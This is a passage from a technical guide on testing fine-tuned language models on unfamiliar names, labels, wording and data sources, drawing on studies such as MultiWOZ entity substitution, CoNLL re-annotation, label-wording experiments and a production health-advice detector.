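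The cause may not matter for the developer's forecast, because if her users resemble a new source, they will bring both a new style and new content. But Fomin notes that leave-one-dataset-out testing can err in either direction if the public datasets don't resemble real traffic, and is too optimistic if they were made by similar methods. The sources can also overlap. In this collection, 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, were exact copies of prompts in another source, so leaving out one source did not remove every copy of its prompts from training.

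An average over sources can also hide failures on individual sources. The classifier using Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of one of the 17 sources, while the one using a small Qwen model detected none of it, though both had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation. This is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

### Fine-tuning for sources outside the training data

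Developers often generate synthetic examples when real ones are scarce. Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lev-3B*, tested whether this also helps with new sources. At Cisco, they fine-tuned a small language model to read computer logs. One of its tasks was to match a log record to one of 130 known attack techniques. They had only 544 real training records, so they had GPT-5.5 write 771 more with new content, giving it one or two real records at a time as a guide to the format. They kept 18 types of log out of training.

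| Training data for the task | Accuracy, familiar log types | Accuracy, withheld log types |
|---|---|---|
| Real records only | 31.3% | 34.8% |
| Real and synthetic records | 35.8% | 34.3% |

The synthetic records raised accuracy by 4.5 points on familiar types and made practically no difference on withheld types. This would be expected if the new records mostly repeated the formats of the old ones, just as a larger sample from the travel generator would contain no new templates. But the changes amount to only six more correct answers out of 134 on familiar types and one fewer out of 178 on withheld types. Each row comes from a single training run, and the model with synthetic data also trained for longer.

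More varied data seems to have improved accuracy on withheld types, which the synthetic records did not. Betthauser and colleagues added 28,740 examples from 35 other log-related tasks, and accuracy on withheld types rose from 34.3% to 42.1%, a difference of 14 records. Accuracy on familiar types hardly changed. This result also comes from a single run. A developer who looked only at familiar types would have kept the synthetic records and seen no reason to add the more varied data.

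The same model also detects abnormal sessions in logs. Its F1 was between 88 and 99 on three computer systems from the training data and 43 on a fourth that the researchers had excluded. F1 also depends on how common abnormal sessions are, so the drop doesn't measure only the effect of an unfamiliar system. But users could not have recognized the system as new from the model's confidence, which was at least 90% for 98% of the excluded system's sessions. The model classified 2,105 abnormal sessions there as normal with high confidence.

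Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) at the technology company LG CNS got a more encouraging result with Korean government data services. In *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, they trained models to answer questions by calling several services in a row, using the output of one call as input to the next. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on 1,781 generated tasks and tested it on 145 others, 31 of which use platforms that never appeared in the training tasks. The table shows how many tasks the model solved in at least one of four attempts. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

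| Test tasks | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out platforms | 9 of 31 (0.29) | 16 of 31 (0.52) |
| All other tasks | 36 of 114 (0.32) | 52 of 114 (0.46) |
| Whole benchmark | 45 of 145 (0.31) | 68 of 145 (0.47) |

The improvement was at least as large on the held-out platforms as elsewhere, though a net gain of seven tasks is too small to show that the improvement there was larger. Counting a task as solved if one of four attempts succeeds is also a generous standard. On a single attempt, the model solved 18% of the whole benchmark before fine-tuning and 31% after.

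The test also required new combinations of functions. The training tasks included about 62% of the functions needed for the 145 test tasks, but none of the 178 links in which one function's output feeds into another. The model may have transferred general habits, such as looking up a code before using it or reading beyond the first page of results. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the untuned model stopped after one page and the tuned model continued. Such habits are useful on any platform, whereas recognising an attack technique in a log requires knowledge of that technique.

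Kim and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning, while Betthauser and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models, one of which had extra synthetic data. The log model also improved on withheld types, from 5.1% to 34.3%, when it first received training data for attack techniques. Neither project trained a matching model with the held-out sources included, so their results don't show how much accuracy those sources would have added.

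## Replacing names and labels in the test set

In a substitution test, a developer replaces a name or label in existing test items with one that doesn't occur in the fine-tuning data, leaves the rest unchanged, and compares the model's scores on the two versions. Unlike a new split, this test can be run on a finished model without retraining.

### Why the items come in pairs

The travel developer could take 500 of her test sentences and replace the city in each with an unlisted one. "I need a flight to Lisbon on 4 March" becomes "I need a flight to Windhoek on 4 March", and the correct answer changes to match.

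In an audit, seen and unseen names differ in more than whether they appeared in the training data, and these other differences may explain part of the large gaps that Augenstein and colleagues found in older entity recognition systems. A substitution test removes most of these differences by keeping the sentence and the type of entity the same. It also uses the same model for both versions, which removes any effect of different training data. But the new names may be harder for reasons other than exposure, such as their length, and a replacement may leave a sentence that no longer makes sense.

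The developer can measure how much the replacement itself lowers the score by making a third version of the test set as a control, in which she replaces each city with another from her list. Suppose the model scores 100% on the original sentences, 98% with different listed cities and 60% with unlisted ones. Then about 2 points of the 40-point loss come from the replacement itself and 38 from the names being unlisted, provided the unlisted names are otherwise similar to the listed ones.

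Pairing also reduces random error, though not by much. Suppose another model gets 475 of 500 original sentences right and 425 of the altered ones, with 60 right only in the original version and 10 right only in the altered one. The standard error of the 10-point difference is √(60 + 10 − 50²/500) / 500, or 1.6 points. It would be 1.9 points if the two scores came from separate sets of sentences. Neither figure accounts for how few new names the test may include, such as only ten cities across the 500 altered sentences.

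### New names in MultiWOZ

The best-known test of this kind uses MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 written conversations in which people ask about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. After each message from the user, a model has to list everything the user has asked for so far. Each entry has a domain, a slot and a value, as in "train, destination, cambridge".

Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, noticed that a few values dominate many of the slots. There are 13 train destinations, but Cambridge accounts for about half of all cases. To measure this for every slot, they used normalised entropy:

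normalised entropy = Σ rᵢ · log_R(1/rᵢ)

R is the number of different values, and rᵢ is the share of value i. The result is 0 if the same value always occurs and 1 if all values are equally common. It is 0.999 for the day of a hotel booking, 0.753 for train destinations and 0.225 for hotel internet, where 10,023 of 10,358 values are "yes".

A figure of 0.753 makes the slot look fairly even, although one value takes half the cases. Qian and colleagues therefore also report log_R(1/r_max), a measure that depends only on the most common value. For Cambridge, this is log₁₃(2), or about 0.27.

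A model can learn to guess the most common value in its training data. In one conversation, the user had mentioned only a day of travel, and a fine-tuned GPT-2 model added Cambridge as the destination, though nobody had named it. The ordinary test rarely penalises such guesses, because Cambridge is the most common destination there too.

To expose the problem, the researchers built a second test set with names that don't occur in the training data. For each slot, they looked for a similar one in the Schema-Guided dataset, another collection of conversations, and took replacement values from it. For example, "Bridge guest house" became "best western of long beach".

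They scored the model by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every entry in the list is exactly right. A fine-tuned BART fell from 56.0% on the original test set to 27.0% on the new one. The abstract uses the plural "models", but the paper gives this result only for BART.

Joint goal accuracy exaggerates the loss per name, because a single wrong entry makes the whole turn count as wrong. If each list had five entries and errors were independent, an accuracy of 89% per entry would give a joint goal accuracy of 0.89⁵ = 56%, and 77% per entry would give 0.77⁵ = 27%. So a loss of 12 points per entry would be enough to produce the 29-point loss in joint goal accuracy.

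Qian and colleagues suspect that BART had memorised names, since it sometimes returned names that weren't in the conversation. When the assistant offered "hotel kings cross", the model recorded "a and b guest house". The same example also suggests a fault in the new test set. The printed reference answer still lists "saint johns college", which the altered conversation never mentions, as well as the cinema that seems to have replaced it. If the scoring program required both, it would have marked a correct answer wrong at that turn.

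### Substitutes that don't fit

A year later, Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Dialogue State Tracking with Weak Supervision and Sparse Data*, tested their own models on this set and on one they made themselves. Their set replaces most values with invented but meaningful ones, and always uses the same replacement for the same value. They describe the 2021 set as less orderly. It replaces only names, departures and destinations, and it draws all the replacements from one pool of names, so a restaurant can become a train stop and a street can become a hotel.

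The table shows joint goal accuracy in percent. TripPy is an earlier model from the same group, and TripPy-R is its successor.

| Test set | TripPy | TripPy-R | TripPy-R with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.3 | 56.0 | – |
| Invented names that fit the slot | 40.1 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| Names from the 2021 set | 29.2 | 29.7 | 36.0 |

TripPy lost 15 points with the fitting names and 26 with the others, even though the set with fitting names replaces more kinds of values. TripPy and BART scored about the same on the 2021 set (29.2% and 27.0%), but apparently for different reasons. TripPy and TripPy-R mostly copy values from the conversation, so they can't easily make up the name of a guest house. Heck and colleagues traced TripPy-R's loss to an earlier step, in which the model decides whether the user has given a value for a slot. Performance at this step fell by a relative 23.3% for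 train slots and 6.4% for the others. Heck and colleagues believe most of the substitutes didn't look like train stops. Performance fell less for taxi slots, because a taxi can go to any kind of place.

The last column supports this explanation. Masking replaces the names in the assistant's messages with a placeholder, so the model has to rely on context. Masking raised accuracy by 6.3 points on the 2021 set but by only 0.8 points on the set with fitting names. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as consistency, so the 11-point difference between TripPy's losses is only a rough measure of the misfit's effect.

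"I need a train to Luigi's Trattoria" is an odd request, so a model that gets it wrong hasn't necessarily failed because the name is new. The score on a test with such substitutes combines the effects of oddness and novelty. Developers should therefore pick substitutes that a real user could put in the same place. Even with names that fit, though, TripPy lost 15 points, which is a serious drop.

Later evidence suggests that exposure to a narrow set of names does cause part of the problem. The organisers of a challenge on spoken dialogue replaced hotel, restaurant and station names in MultiWOZ's test data with unseen ones and shifted all times by a constant. In *OLISIA*, Jacqmin, Druart and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one T5 model on the ordinary training data and another on a version in which they had swapped in many names from OpenStreetMap, a public map database. Accuracy rose from 32.2%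 to 40.2% with a synthetic voice and from 28.3% to 35.5% with human speakers. Both models took the same test, so any oddness in it can't explain the difference. Some of the gain may come from times, which they had also randomised in training.

Their procedure for replacing names also works for a test set. They chose a new value for each distinct value in a conversation's reference answers and recorded the pairs. They then used these pairs to replace the names in the text, so a hotel's new name stays the same from one message to the next. They replaced the longest names first, which prevents errors with names inside other names, such as "York" in "New York".

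### Letters instead of labels

A tester can also keep the names and replace the labels. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses this method to test whether large language models recognise names or just recall what kind of thing each name refers to. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on CoNLL, the news collection that also appears in the audits. They repeated the experiment on CleanCoNLL, a corrected version that users must assemble with scripts, so its finished text is unlikely to have been in the pretraining data.

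The usual labels are ORG, PER, LOC and MISC, for organisations, persons, locations and miscellaneous names. The researchers changed them to A, B, C and D, so "Havel", for example, was labelled B instead of PER. The instructions defined each letter in one variant, while in the other the model had to infer the meanings from the training examples.

F1 hardly changed. Averaged over the eight models, it changed by −0.17 points on CoNLL with explanations and +0.01 without them, and by −0.04 and +0.02 on CleanCoNLL. Zhan and colleagues also tested the models without fine-tuning, giving them only five examples in the prompt, and F1 was far lower. They argue that a model that had memorised the names and their labels in pretraining would have done well without fine-tuning too. From both results they conclude that the models do not rely on memorised entity-label pairs.

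Because the names in the test never changed, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the models can label Havel correctly without the word "person". A model that memorises names during fine-tuning can learn that Havel is B as easily as that Havel is PER. Even a plain list of the training names would score the same under both labelling schemes. By Tu and Lignos's count, about half the mentions in the English CoNLL test occur in the training data with the same label, so such a list would help considerably.

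The low scores with five examples don't show how much the models depend on familiar names either, because a model can know a name well and still break labelling rules it has hardly seen. Under CoNLL's rules, "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" is miscellaneous. The fine-tuned Llama model labelled it a location, which the researchers attributed to what it had learned in pretraining. They also credited Llama's wide knowledge of the world for finding the name Marcello Cuttitta, which an older system had missed. Measuring the models' dependence on familiar names would require replacing those names.

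### New wording for the options

Label wording matters more when a model chooses among options that the user describes in words. A company might sort messages by its own department names, which may differ from the names in the training data. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured the effect with a small Russian-language model that scores each option separately against the request. The test has 1,000 requests in 18 categories, such as alarms, weather and news. The requests stayed the same while the category names changed.

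The main comparison tests two releases of the model on six sets of names. The later release was trained on several names for each category. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the earlier release first. Guessing would give 20% with five options and 5.6% with eighteen.

| Category names | In the training data? | Five options | Eighteen options |
|---|---|---|---|
| English keyword | yes | 95.7 / 96.2 | 89.4 / 90.0 |
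| Ordinary Russian word | yes | 95.6 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 89.2 |
| Descriptive sentence | no | 93.9 / 95.8 | 84.8 / 87.8 |
| Russian phrase | mainly the later release | 88.1 / 95.7 | 70.3 / 88.5 |
| Department name | no | 83.5 / 86.9 | 63.2 / 73.3 |
| Jargon borrowed from English | three names, later release | 63.3 / 85.5 | 43.1 / 64.0 |

With eighteen options, the earlier release's score fell 45 points when jargon replaced the ordinary Russian words. A test that used only the original category names would have shown 88% and missed this drop. But descriptive sentences lowered the same release's score by less than 4 points, presumably because they plainly describe what each category contains.

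Beskorovainyi tried four more sets of names. With five options, the earlier release scored 85.6% on identifiers such as ALARM_SCN, which contain the English keyword, 64.8% on office slang, 40.3% on three-letter abbreviations, and 26.5% on letter codes with no stated meaning. The last score is close to chance, but a person who had never seen the codes would also have to guess. Such codes are useful in a test if customers will use them. Otherwise they have the same fault as replacing restaurants with train stops.

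Training on varied names helped with some kinds of wording. The later release was trained on many other category names in several forms, including English words in Cyrillic letters. Its accuracy on jargon was 22 points higher than the earlier release's with five options and 21 points higher with eighteen. The author had added those forms to raise the jargon score, but had not trained the model on the jargon vocabulary itself. In a later pair of runs with the same random seed, adding the Cyrillic forms and shortened versions of them raised jargon accuracy by 20 and 26 points. On the abbreviations, the later release was no better than the earlier one.

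A thousand requests make these results look more precise than they are, because each set has only 18 names. When Beskorovainyi resampled the categories as well as the requests, the 21-point gain on jargon had an interval of 5 to 40 points. A single category can also determine the outcome. With slang and eighteen options, the later release got a net 48 more requests right, but one category contributed 62, so it did slightly worse across the other 17. Each style also has only one set of names, written by someone in the author's project. The loss on jargon therefore applies to these 18 names in one Russian task, and another company's jargon could be easier or harder.

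### Names the model knows from pretraining

A fine-tuned model can gain a lot from names it knows from pretraining. *IRC-Bench* (Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin, 2026) used a language model to turn interview transcripts into short first-person stories and then remove the name of one person, place or event from each. In one story, the event to identify is the attack on Pearl Harbor, described as a surprise attack on a naval base in Hawaii, after which the government forcibly relocated Japanese Americans.

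The researchers split the data by entity, with 8,635 entities for training and 2,468 others for the test. Fine-tuning raised the share of exactly correct answers by Llama 3.1 8B from 13.9% to 38.9%. GPT-4o, with five examples in its prompt, reached 31.6%. Neither the stories nor the fine-tuning answers contained the missing names, so Llama must have learned most of them in pretraining, and fine-tuning trained it to use that knowledge.

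Aperstein and colleagues therefore argue that test entities in the pretraining data are not a leak for a model without fine-tuning, because the task measures knowledge of entities. For a fine-tuned model, they claim only that no correct test answer was also a correct answer in training. This claim covers the label rule in *STUN-Bench* but not the mention rule. A story about Rosa Parks also names Montgomery, Alabama, so a test entity could still appear as a clue in a training story.

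The same reasoning limits what an entity-disjoint test can show, so the 38.9% may not hold for entities that pretraining hardly covered. Aperstein and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on this coverage, which is extensive for celebrities and very sparse for purely local places. They didn't measure the effect directly, but they found that GPT-4o, with five examples, named 24% of the people and 44% of the places, and they suggest that many of the people were obscure.

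How much this matters depends on the task. The travel model only has to copy a name out of the request, which it can do even with a name that wasn't in its training data if the sentence makes clear that it's a destination. In Heck and colleagues' test, invented names were less of a problem than real names in the wrong slots. But if the name is the only clue, as with the letter codes, pretraining can't help with a private product name or an internal code. The performance gap between seen and unseen names may then be much wider than a test with famous substitutes suggests.

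Suppose 25% of travel requests name an unlisted place. Four fifths of these requests name well-known cities, and the model gets 90% of them right. The rest name new resorts or use local nicknames, and it gets 40% of those right. Accuracy on unlisted places is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 80%. If the developer takes all her substitutes from an atlas, she will measure 90% and expect unlisted places to cause errors in 2.5% of all requests, when the real figure is 5%. She can avoid this by scoring two groups of substitutes separately, one of well-known cities and one of names that are unlikely to appear in any of the model's training data, such as resorts that opened after its pretraining data ends.

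## Freshly collected test sets and records from deployed models

A new sample is test data collected separately from the training data, for the same task. The travel developer could get one by saving and labelling the first 500 requests that arrive after release. Names, wording, topics and sources then change together, as they do in deployment. This makes a new sample more realistic than a rearranged or edited dataset, but it also makes a lower score harder to explain. The new items may be harder for any model, or their labellers may have followed different rules.

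### Seven tasks on four kinds of test

Søgaard and colleagues compared random splits with new samples on seven language tasks. They also made two deliberately difficult splits of each original dataset, to see whether either would predict the score on new text. One puts the longest sentences, about a tenth of the data, in the test set. For the other, they tried to make the test set as distant as possible from the training set.

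For the distant split, they measured how far apart examples are with the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving more probability or moving it further takes more effort. Finding the most distant split of a large dataset would take far too long, so they approximated it by picking one example at random, putting its nearest neighbours in the test set and training on everything else. They did this five times with different starting points and averaged the results. In the travel data, one such test set might consist of sentences that resemble "what's the cheapest way to Oslo".

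The scores are error reductions:

error reduction = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Here p is the model's score and b is the score of a baseline, which is random guessing for most of the tasks. A value of 0.8 means the model avoids 80% of the errors guessing would make, and a negative value means it does worse than guessing.

| Task | Source of the new sample | Random | Long sentences | Distant | New sample |
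|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | another news organisation | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Swapped-word detection | another collection of books | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Word classification | another collection of books | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| News classification | the following year | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Emoji prediction | the following day | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
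| Headline writing | the following year | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |

(For headlines, the baseline copies the article's first sentence. The seventh task, predicting how much editing a translation needs, has an error measure where lower is better. The error was 0.626 on the random split, 0.711 on the distant split and 0.767 on the new sample.)

The random split overstated performance on all seven tasks, but by very different amounts. In swapped-word detection, a model decides whether two neighbouring words have changed places. If guessing gets half the answers right, the error reductions correspond to an accuracy of about 90% on the random split and 73% on the new sample. For tagging, headlines, emoji and news, error reduction differed by only 0.03 to 0.06.

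The distant split came closer on average, with a typical difference from the new sample of about 0.10 across the seven tasks, compared with 0.17 for the random split. But it still overestimated performance on four tasks and underestimated it on the other three. On emoji prediction, the model scored worse than guessing on the distant split but beat guessing on the next day's tweets. This is likely because a day's tweets cover many topics, while the distant test set is a single cluster of similar ones. Testing on long sentences was no more reliable. On emoji and news, it gave higher scores than the random split, apparently because a longer text contains more clues.

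The type of test also affected which of two taggers scored higher. One had a final layer that chooses the tags for a whole sentence together, and the other did not. The tagger with this layer scored 0.962 on random splits and 0.927 on the new sample, while the one without it scored 0.952 and 0.930. The difference on the new sample is small, but Søgaard and colleagues found it statistically significant, so a developer who relied on random splits would have picked the slightly worse tagger for the new text.

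These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. None of the systems was a fine-tuned language model. Where the researchers used a pretrained model such as BERT, they used it only to turn sentences into lists of numbers for a small classifier. The new samples also differ from the old data in more than vocabulary. The tagging sample comes from a separately annotated corpus, and the researchers acknowledge that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result.

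### Entity taggers on news from 24 years later

In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) tested fine-tuned models on a new test set for CoNLL, the news collection that Tu and Lignos audited. They built the new set to match the original as closely as possible. Almost all the original test articles are Reuters stories from 5 to 7 December 1996, and the new ones are Reuters stories from the same days in 2020, with nearly the same total number of words.

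They also took care to follow the original labelling rules. They mixed old articles in with the new ones during annotation, and their labels for the old articles matched the originals with an F1 of 95.5. Two annotators who labelled some of the same articles agreed at 96.2.

They trained more than 20 models five times each on the original 1990s training data and compared F1 on the two test sets. The table shows the relative change in F1 for some of these models. The dates are approximate because developers did not always publish the period their pretraining text covers.

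| Model | Latest pretraining text | Change in F1 on 2020 news |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 2014 | −20.3% |
| Stanford NER | none | −13.3% |
| Flair | 2014 | −5.6% |
| BERT, large | 2018 | −2.0% |
| T5, large | 2019 | −0.6% |
| RoBERTa, large | 2019 | +0.6% |
| LUKE | 2019 | +1.1% |

The older systems lost a lot of performance, while the best fine-tuned Transformers lost none, even though they were fine-tuned on news more than two decades old. In most model families, larger models also lost less performance than smaller ones.

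The losses could have come from the passage of time or from overuse of the old test set. Researchers had been choosing methods by their CoNLL scores for almost 20 years, so some improvements might have worked only on those articles. Liu and Ritter found that, across the models, each point gained on the old test set brought about 2.7 points on the new one. If the improvements were specific to the old test set, it should have brought less than one. This doesn't rule out overfitting in individual systems, so they also randomly re-split the original collection and retrained the models. Most scored slightly higher on the re-split test data than on the usual test set, by up to 3%, which gives no sign that they depended on the old test articles.

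The higher scores on the random division could be due to articles from the same days, with many of the same names, appearing in both the training and test sets. The usual test set covers a few days in December. But the researchers tried only one new division, and they note that it may have been easy by chance.

The gap in time between the training and test text seems to be the better explanation. ELMo, an older pretrained model, had a 5.7% drop in F1 when its pretraining text was news from 2007 to 2011. When the researchers pretrained it on news from 2016 to 2019 instead, and kept the 1990s training data for the task, the drop shrank to 1.4%, almost entirely because F1 on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8. They also continued RoBERTa's pretraining on news from single years between 2007 and 2019. More recent news tended to give better results on the 2020 test, though the correlation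 was moderate (0.55).

A model can do well on names that are absent from its fine-tuning data if its pretraining data includes recent text. Liu and Ritter do not separate new names from other changes in language, but they suggest doing so in future work.

The small losses also fit Tu and Lignos's audit, in which almost half the mentions in the CoNLL test were unseen. In the audit, BERT's recall was 96.5% on seen mentions and 87.9% on unseen ones. If the unseen share rose to 80% in the 2020 articles and nothing else changed, BERT's overall recall would fall from 92.4% to 0.2 × 96.5 + 0.8 × 87.9 = 89.6%, a relative loss of 3%. The old test score was a fairly good forecast because the test already contained many new names. The travel developer can't expect her test score to be as good a forecast, because her test contains no new names.

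The 2020 test is also easier than many deployments, because it uses the same type of text from the same news agency as the training data. Liu and Ritter note that Twitter didn't exist when CoNLL appeared, and a tagger trained on CoNLL might have to process tweets in deployment. But they also cite a study by Agarwal and Nenkova, which found that the performance of a tagger using RoBERTa didn't deteriorate over time on tweets from 2014 to 2019.

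### Using the untrained model as a control

A fine-tuned model may do worse on new data because the new data is harder. The developer can check this by running the base model (the same model before fine-tuning) on both test sets. Neither fine-tuning nor repeated tuning against the old test set can have raised the base model's score on it, so a similar drop suggests that the new items are harder.

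*Mobile AI Factory* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) contains the scores needed for this comparison. It describes a system that builds small language models for phones. A large language model proposes one change at a time to the training data or settings. The system then fine-tunes the small model again, scores it on a fixed held-out set of up to 1,000 examples, and keeps the change if the score improves. One run included 109 of these evaluations.

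Repeatedly selecting models on a held-out set can inflate the score, even if the system never trains on that set. Suppose 100 models have a true accuracy of 60%. On 1,000 examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 64%. The effect is smaller when all the models take the same test, because they tend to benefit from the same easy items.

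Li and colleagues therefore tested the final models on further examples that had played no part in training or selection. These seem to be unused rows of the same public datasets, so the comparison measures the effect of selection more than the effect of new vocabulary, but the control works the same way for both. For spam detection, the held-out set had used the whole test portion, and too few spam messages remained for a second test.

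Each cell below gives the score on the held-out set, then on the further examples. Scores from two identical training runs can differ by up to 0.015, so smaller changes mean little.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Same model, untrained | Claude Sonnet 5, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion classification | 0.598 / 0.525 | 0.378 / 0.393 | 0.481 / 0.515 |
| Intent classification | 0.937 / 0.882 | 0.766 / 0.704 | 0.933 / 0.894 |
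| Parsing of nested commands | 0.599 / 0.562 | 0.003 / 0.002 | 0.242 / 0.221 |
| Function calling | 0.852 / 0.816 | 0.818 / 0.808 | 0.875 / 0.870 |
| Fine-grained entities | 0.653 / 0.619 | 0.284 / 0.292 | 0.587 / 0.594 |
| Grammar correction | 0.565 / 0.534 | 0.435 / 0.411 | 0.506 / 0.504 |
| Biomedical entities | 0.830 / 0.828 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.606 / 0.652 |

On intent classification, which sorts requests into 151 categories, the fine-tuned model's score fell by 0.055 and the untrained model's by 0.062. Claude's score also fell, so the further examples were evidently harder, and the drop does not indicate an inflated score. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion for grammar correction, where the fine-tuned model's score fell by 0.031 and the untrained model's by 0.024. The evidence there is weaker because the scores of Claude and another large model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, hardly changed.

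Emotion classification had the largest drop, 0.073, even though the untrained model and Claude both did better on the further examples, so the original score was probably inflated by more than 0.073. A different mix of emotions could also explain some of this, since the system had balanced the held-out set across labels.

A stable score can also be misleading. On biomedical entities, the fine-tuned model scored the same on both sets, while Claude scored 0.046 higher on the further examples. If those examples were easier, the fine-tuned model should perhaps have improved too.

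The control fails if the untrained model scores close to zero, as it does on nested commands, because its score has no room to fall. In another run on intent classification, the system chose a smaller model, and after fine-tuning its score fell from 0.884 to 0.822 between the two test sets. Before fine-tuning, its scores were 0.114 and 0.111, which would suggest that the sets were equally hard, but the larger untrained model's score fell by 0.062 on the same examples. A developer whose base model can't do the task at all needs another control, such as a general model with a few examples in its prompt.

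### When the labelling rules differ

The control compares how hard the inputs are for a model, but a score can also fall because the new labels follow different conventions from the original ones. Suppose the travel developer's generator labels the destination in "a flight to New York City" as "New York City", but the person who labels the real requests writes "New York". A fine-tuned model that had learned the original rule perfectly would be marked wrong on this request.

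Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026), in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, report what is probably a large drop of this kind. At the tutoring company Preply, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model to mark where English learners use any of 34 grammar concepts, such as the past perfect, when speaking in lessons, and whether each use is correct. They tested it on 2,977 human-labelled utterances from real lessons and on 200 utterances written and labelled by GPT-5.5.

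| What has to match | Real lessons, F1 | Utterances by GPT-5.5, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar concept | 92.58 | 93.50 |
| At least half of the marked text | 94.53 | 93.75 |
| Exactly the marked text | 87.61 | 62.92 |

The other two rows show that the model still named the right concepts and marked roughly the right words, so the 25-point drop in the last row is unlikely to mean that it fails on unfamiliar sentences. The two sets had different rules for where a marked passage starts and ends, and Celikik and colleagues consider the drop consistent with that difference. They didn't relabel the 200 utterances under the original rules, which would have shown whether the rules caused the drop. Scoring partial matches as well as exact ones is an easy way to notice this problem.

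The study also has a test set of 689 human-labelled utterances that mirrors the product's ordinary traffic. The researchers removed these utterances from the training data, but the test and training data still come from the same platform. The model correctly identified the concept, the exact words and the judgement of correctness for 85.2% of all annotations in this test set, and for 55.6% of those that mark a learner's mistake. Mistakes make up only 16.5% of the annotations, so they have little influence on the overall score, although finding them is one of the product's main purposes.

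Preply also ran an experiment with actual users, in which learners who had the new feature engaged with their progress 15.8% more. This result comes from deployment, but it reflects the whole feature and doesn't show how often the model was right, since measuring that requires labeling production data.

### A health-advice detector in production

Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) labeled such data in *Backprompting*. They built a detector at IBM that checks whether a language model's output contains health advice. The public training data for this task is mostly text written by people, such as sentences from medical research, while the deployed detector checks text generated by language models.

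To narrow this gap, they had a language model write a question that each training text might answer, and then answer it. The resulting texts covered similar topics in the style of a language model. They grouped these texts by similarity, labelled one in each group by hand and gave the rest of the group the same label.

They fine-tuned four versions of the detector, a BART model with about 400 million parameters. The first was trained on the public datasets and the second on generated text only. The third, the one-stage version, was trained on public health texts and generated text on general subjects. The fourth, the two-stage version, had the same training and then a further round on generated health texts.

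The benchmark has 402 texts, 241 of which contain health advice. The production sample has 5,000 outputs: 8 contain health advice, 350 concern health without giving advice, and 4,642 are about other things. In the table, the last two columns are calculated from the paper's published rates, and the last row shows a detector that always outputs "no".

| Detector | Accuracy, benchmark | Accuracy, production | False alarms | Advice found |
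|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 81.34% | 96.10% | about 194 | about 7 of 8 |
| Generated data | 82.09% | 97.54% | 123 | 8 of 8 |
| One-stage | 75.62% | 99.24% | 35 | 5 of 8 |
| Two-stage | 85.32% | 97.14% | 143 | 8 of 8 |
| Always "no" | 40.05% | 99.84% | 0 | 0 of 8 |

All four versions scored higher in production than on the benchmark, but that doesn't mean they worked better there. Only 8 of the 5,000 production items were positive, so accuracy depends almost entirely on false alarms, and a detector that never finds anything is more accurate than all four.

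The ranking of the detectors also changed. The one-stage version was the worst of the four on the benchmark but the most accurate in production. The paper doesn't recommend either version, but it calls the one-stage detector the best performer on production data and suggests that it benefited from seeing the widest range of texts. It raised few false alarms, which is an advantage, and the difference from the other versions is statistically significant. However, the published rates imply that it missed 3 of the 8 pieces of advice in production, while the two-stage version missed none. It had also found the smallest share of the advice on the benchmark, 72% compared with 85% for the two-stage version. The benchmark therefore showed a problem with missed advice that the production accuracy did not.

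False-alarm rates were much higher on the benchmark than in production. Judging from the paper's figures, the one-stage version wrongly flagged about 19% of the benchmark's negative texts and the two-stage version about 14%. In production, the rates were 0.7% and 2.9%. The change in the share of positive texts can't explain this, because a false-alarm rate counts only negative texts. The negative texts must have been easier in production, where 93% of them had nothing to do with health. Both versions had trained on nearly 10,000 generated texts of that kind, but the two-stage version's last round of training was mostly on health texts, which may have made it more likely to flag a text.

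Even so, most alarms were false. The two-stage version was 97% accurate, but it raised 151 alarms to find 8 pieces of advice, so about 19 in 20 alarms were wrong. Someone who has to review the alarms will care more about this ratio than about accuracy.

The production sample contains only eight cases of advice, too few to estimate precisely how often each version misses it. A detector that misses 31% of all advice would still find all eight about 5% of the time, so finding all eight rules out only very poor detectors. The sample also comes from one continuous period, and Cheng and colleagues warn that it may not represent later traffic. At a rate of 8 in 5,000, a team that wanted 300 real cases of advice would have to label nearly 190,000 outputs. It could avoid most of that work by first using a model to search for likely cases, as Celikik and colleagues did to collect learners' mistakes.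 It would then need an ordinary random sample as well to measure false alarms.

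## How to build a split that holds out names, templates and sources

To find out whether a model fails on new names without waiting for real requests, a developer can split her existing data so that the test set contains names, wording or sources that the model did not train on. Most of the work is deciding, before training, which examples have to stay on the same side of the split.

### Deciding what to hold out

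The travel developer should begin by listing what will be new in deployment. She expects cities and wording that aren't in her training data, so she holds out some of each. A developer at an airline with exactly 200 destinations could train on all of them and would hold out only wording. If the travel developer's model will serve a second agency, she should hold out all the data from one agency.

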